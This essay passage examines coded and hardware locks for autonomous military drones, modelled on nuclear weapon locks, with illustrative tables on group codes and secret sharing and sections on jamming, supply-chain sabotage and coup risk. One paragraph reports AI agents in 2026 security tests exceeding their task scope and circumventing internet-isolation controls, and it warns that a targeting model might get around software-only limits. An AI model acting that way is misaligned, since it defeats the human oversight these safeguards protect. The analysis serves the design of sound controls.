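The best design for a drone would probably combine the first two places. A small, separate processor would check the signed order using its own clock and position sensor, and only that processor could close the arming circuit. The targeting model could request an attack but not alter the limits.

*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) calls for a stricter safeguard, "non-self-execution". A model's output must never directly trigger the use of force, and staff must be able to reject it without disrupting their other work. If this means a person must approve each attack, it rules out autonomous weapons. The separate processor is a weaker safeguard, because it would approve any request that fell within the order.

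Even a weaker version of the nuclear lock is worth having. During security tests in July 2026, AI agents exceeded the scope of their tasks and circumvented controls meant to isolate them from the internet, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The targeting software in a small drone has nothing like those agents' skill at breaking into computers, but a model that directs a whole force might. Such a model may be able to get around limits that exist only in software it can reach, so at least one limit should be in hardware it cannot rewrite.

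Hardware locks are not a complete answer, since they run software too. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls (2024)*, which proposes licensing AI chips through their built-in software, acknowledges possible attacks but argues that they might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat on thousands of chips. That is more reassuring about smugglers than about an enemy state or an AI model that needs to defeat only the lock on its own computer.

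### One code or twenty: an illustration

Nuclear engineers had a practical reason not to use the same code in every weapon. Anderson explains that technicians who exposed a lock to replace its power supply might learn the code, and with a universal code they would then know how to unlock every weapon. With group codes, each shared by a small batch of weapons, they would know how to unlock only that batch.

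Suppose that an army has 1,000 drones and that each delivery of a code has a 5 per cent chance of failing, independently of the others. These figures are invented for the arithmetic. The army could send one code to the whole force, a different code to each of twenty groups of 50 drones, or a separate code to every drone:

| Arrangement | Drones exposed by one stolen code | Deliveries needed | Drones idle on average | Chance that every drone gets its code |
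| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One shared code | 1,000 | 1 | 50 | 95% |
| Twenty group codes | 50 | 20 | 50 | 36% |
| One code per drone | 1 | 1,000 | 50 | Practically zero |

An average of 50 drones, 5 per cent of the 1,000, are idle in each case. With a shared code, the army usually loses nothing, but one time in twenty it loses the use of the entire force. With group codes, it will probably be missing a group or two, but it is almost certain to have most of its drones. A commander can plan around the loss of 50 drones much more easily than around a small chance of having none.

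If the army sends each code twice and the attempts are independent, the chance of missing both falls to 0.25 per cent, and only two or three drones are idle on average. But the attempts may well not be independent, because a jammer that blocks the first message will probably block the second. It could also block messages to all twenty groups at once if they are in the same area.

Group codes also protect against theft only if the army stores them separately. A thief who opens a safe containing all twenty could unlock the whole force. Anderson describes the need for a one-way relationship, in which headquarters can work out each weapon's code from a master code but nobody can work out the master code from a single weapon. He states that American nuclear systems now use public-key cryptography for this, though Bellovin had found no sign of it in 2004. With signed orders, a thief would target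 the official's private key, which might work for all 1,000 weapons.

### Three officials out of five: an illustration

One way to protect the private key is to divide it among several officials, a method called secret sharing. Anderson explains it with geometry. The secret code is the height at which a plane crosses a vertical axis, and each official receives one point on the plane. Any three officials can reconstruct the plane and find the code, because three points that don't lie on one line determine a plane. Two officials can't find it, because infinitely many planes pass through their two points.

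Suppose five officials hold shares. Each is available 80 per cent of the time and corrupt 5 per cent of the time, and the chances for each official are independent of those for the others. Again the figures are purely illustrative:

| Who must agree | Chance that enough officials are available | Chance that enough are corrupt to release the force by themselves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One official, acting alone | 80% | 5% |
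| Any two of five | 99% | 2.3% |
| Any three of five | 94% | 0.1% |
| All five | 33% | About 1 in 3 million |

The three-of-five rule handles both absence and corruption better than a single official does, because it still works with two members absent and a plot needs three corrupt members. Requiring all five protects very well against corruption but would leave the force unusable two-thirds of the time.

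These good results depend on the five people being independent of one another. If one person appoints all five and chooses them for personal loyalty, the chance of a corrupt majority could be as high as the chance that this person is corrupt. If that chance is 5 per cent, it is more than forty times the figure in the table. Availability also depends on independence, since one missile might kill all five if they work in the same building.

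Adding checks helps less when the people doing them rely on one another, as they tend to. Five checks that each miss an error one time in ten would together miss it only once in 100,000 if they were independent, but five officials might each sign an order assuming that someone else had read it. In 2007 a US Air Force bomber flew from North Dakota to Louisiana with six live nuclear warheads that its crew thought were dummies. Anderson recounts that the handlers used an out-of-date schedule, the ground crew did not look through the inspection windows, the control centre did not check the missiles' numbers, and the navigator did not look at the wing that carried them. The warheads were missing for 36 hours.

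Civilian control also depends on who the scheme's members are. In Anderson's example, where a country's prime minister has been killed, any two cabinet ministers, any three generals, or one minister and two generals can release a weapon. This keeps the weapon usable, but three generals could release it without any civilian. To keep civilian control, a government would have to require at least one minister in every combination and accept that no weapon could be released if no minister survived.

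### If the enemy jams the signal

A lock that depends on messages gives the enemy a reason to block them. An article on War on the Rocks, a defence website, notes that American forces are preparing for possible combat in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications, and describes autonomous weapons as increasingly critical for this reason. A weapon that needed permission during its mission would lose much of its purpose in those conditions.

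This is a good argument against a lock that needs contact in flight, but a much weaker one against a lock that opens at launch. If officials sign the order beforehand, the drone can carry it and check the limits by itself. War on the Rocks places human judgment at the same stage, before anyone deploys the weapon. Headquarters may then be unable to revoke the order, so an expiry time would have to end the authorization when a remote "kill switch" could not.

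What a weapon should do after losing contact is a separate choice. Scharre sets out three possibilities:

- **Fail-safe.** It attacks only targets that people have already approved and does not use lethal force to defend itself.
- **Fail-dangerous.** It attacks only approved targets but may use limited force in self-defence.
- **Fail-deadly.** It may also attack new targets that it finds for itself.

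The Department of Defense's 2012 directive required that semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned vehicles not select new targets after losing contact with their operators. Applying that rule to every autonomous weapon would remove the ability that distinguishes them, which is selecting targets without an operator. A signed order could instead let a weapon select new targets for a short time in a small area, which would limit the harm but not prevent it.

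Jamming can also interfere with the sensors and navigation that a weapon needs to stay within its limits. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, argues that a weapon should lose permissions at once when this happens and regain them slowly. Otherwise an enemy could jam in short bursts and use the gaps to influence when the weapon may fire. Oktenli would also tie each authorization to the sensor readings, target track and software version it was based on, so that the authorization would lapse if any of them changed before the attack.

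Oktenli considers the objection that an enemy would then jam continuously to create a sanctuary. He answers that the enemy is jamming anyway, and that leaving a weapon with full authority "simply converts uncertainty into permission". The weapon could still navigate, relay data or return to base, and it might still attack some targets that several of its own sensors could confirm. This reduces the problem, but where those sensors cannot confirm a target, the enemy still gets a sanctuary for as long as the jamming lasts, and a government that wants the lock has to accept this.

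### If the enemy takes over the lock

An enemy might use the lock to disable the force, either by stealing the signing key and cancelling every order, or by hiding a fault in the chip that checks signatures and triggering it on the first day of a war. Directive 3000.09 lists "infiltration into the industrial supply chain" among the possible causes of failure, as Human Rights Watch noted. Using the same kind of lock in every weapon would make such an attack more rewarding.

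The obvious remedy is to have no remote "off" command, so that a drone keeps an accepted order until the order expires, but this would prevent the owner from stopping a mistaken attack. Scharre discusses a similar idea, cutting a weapon's communications to keep hackers out, and thinks it would be a strange choice because malicious software could still get in during maintenance, and nobody could then regain control. His argument is persuasive for weapons that can do a lot of damage over a long mission. For a small munition with twenty minutes of flight left, an expiry time might be enough.

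A more promising approach is to avoid relying on a single lock. The army could use several designs, give each group separate keys, and require more signatures to cancel orders for the whole force than for one group. It could also have competing agencies try to break each other's protections, as Anderson says happens at the nuclear laboratories. These measures cost money and make mistakes more likely, so they would be easier to justify for a few hundred powerful weapons than for a hundred thousand cheap ones.

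### If soldiers leave it open

A nuclear lock rarely gets in anyone's way because nobody fires the weapon. Even so, SAC left its Minuteman panels set to eight zeros. Soldiers who need drones every day would have a stronger motive to get round a lock. If a platoon loses its air cover because a signature arrives late, its officers will soon want a supply of orders signed in advance.

The pressure is worse for defensive weapons because they must fire quickly. Scharre counts at least 30 countries with systems that can shoot down incoming rockets or missiles under human supervision, without waiting for approval of each shot. No minister could sign an order each time in the seconds available, so the order would have to cover a mode of operation, perhaps allowing a ship to defend itself within a few miles for the length of its voyage. Such a long permission is much less worrying for a weapon that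 fires only at incoming missiles than for one that targets people.

Designers can make it harder to leave the lock open by setting a maximum duration, so that even a valid order expires after, say, two days. They could also include the signature in the mission order that the unit needs anyway, much as the Minuteman unlock code came to be included in the launch order. Neither measure stops an overworked official from signing whatever arrives, or from approving an area the size of a country. Someone outside the command would have to review the orders and notice when signing them had become a formality.

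### If the key holder is the danger

A coded lock gives power to whoever holds the key. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* notes that several South Korean commanders refused orders during the 2024 constitutional crisis, and says this probably prevented something worse. If a president held the only signing key for a fleet of drones, the lock would accept his order to use them against his own citizens as genuine, and far fewer soldiers would be in a position to refuse it.

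The nuclear locks did not restrain the person at the top who controlled the codes. Nuclear weapons are of little use for arresting a parliament or holding a capital, but drones might be quite good at both. Giving one person sole authority over drones, as in the nuclear arrangement, could therefore leave civilians less secure against their own government than having no central key.

Forethought suggests several rules that would suit a different kind of lock: approval by more than one party, geographical limits, and a cap on how much autonomous force any one person can command. A drone could reject any order to operate on domestic territory that lacked a signature from outside the executive, perhaps from a court or a legislative committee. This would slow the response to an invasion, so the rule would need an exception for defence, which a president planning a coup would try to use.

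Forethought points out that the Department of Defense could rescind its directive on autonomous weapons at any time. A statute would be harder to change, and it would be harder still to secretly gather keys held by separate institutions. But the executive buys the drones and employs the people who maintain them, so it might be able to install new public keys without the other institutions' consent and replace their signatures with its own. To prevent this, those institutions would also need a share in the key that authorizes software updates.
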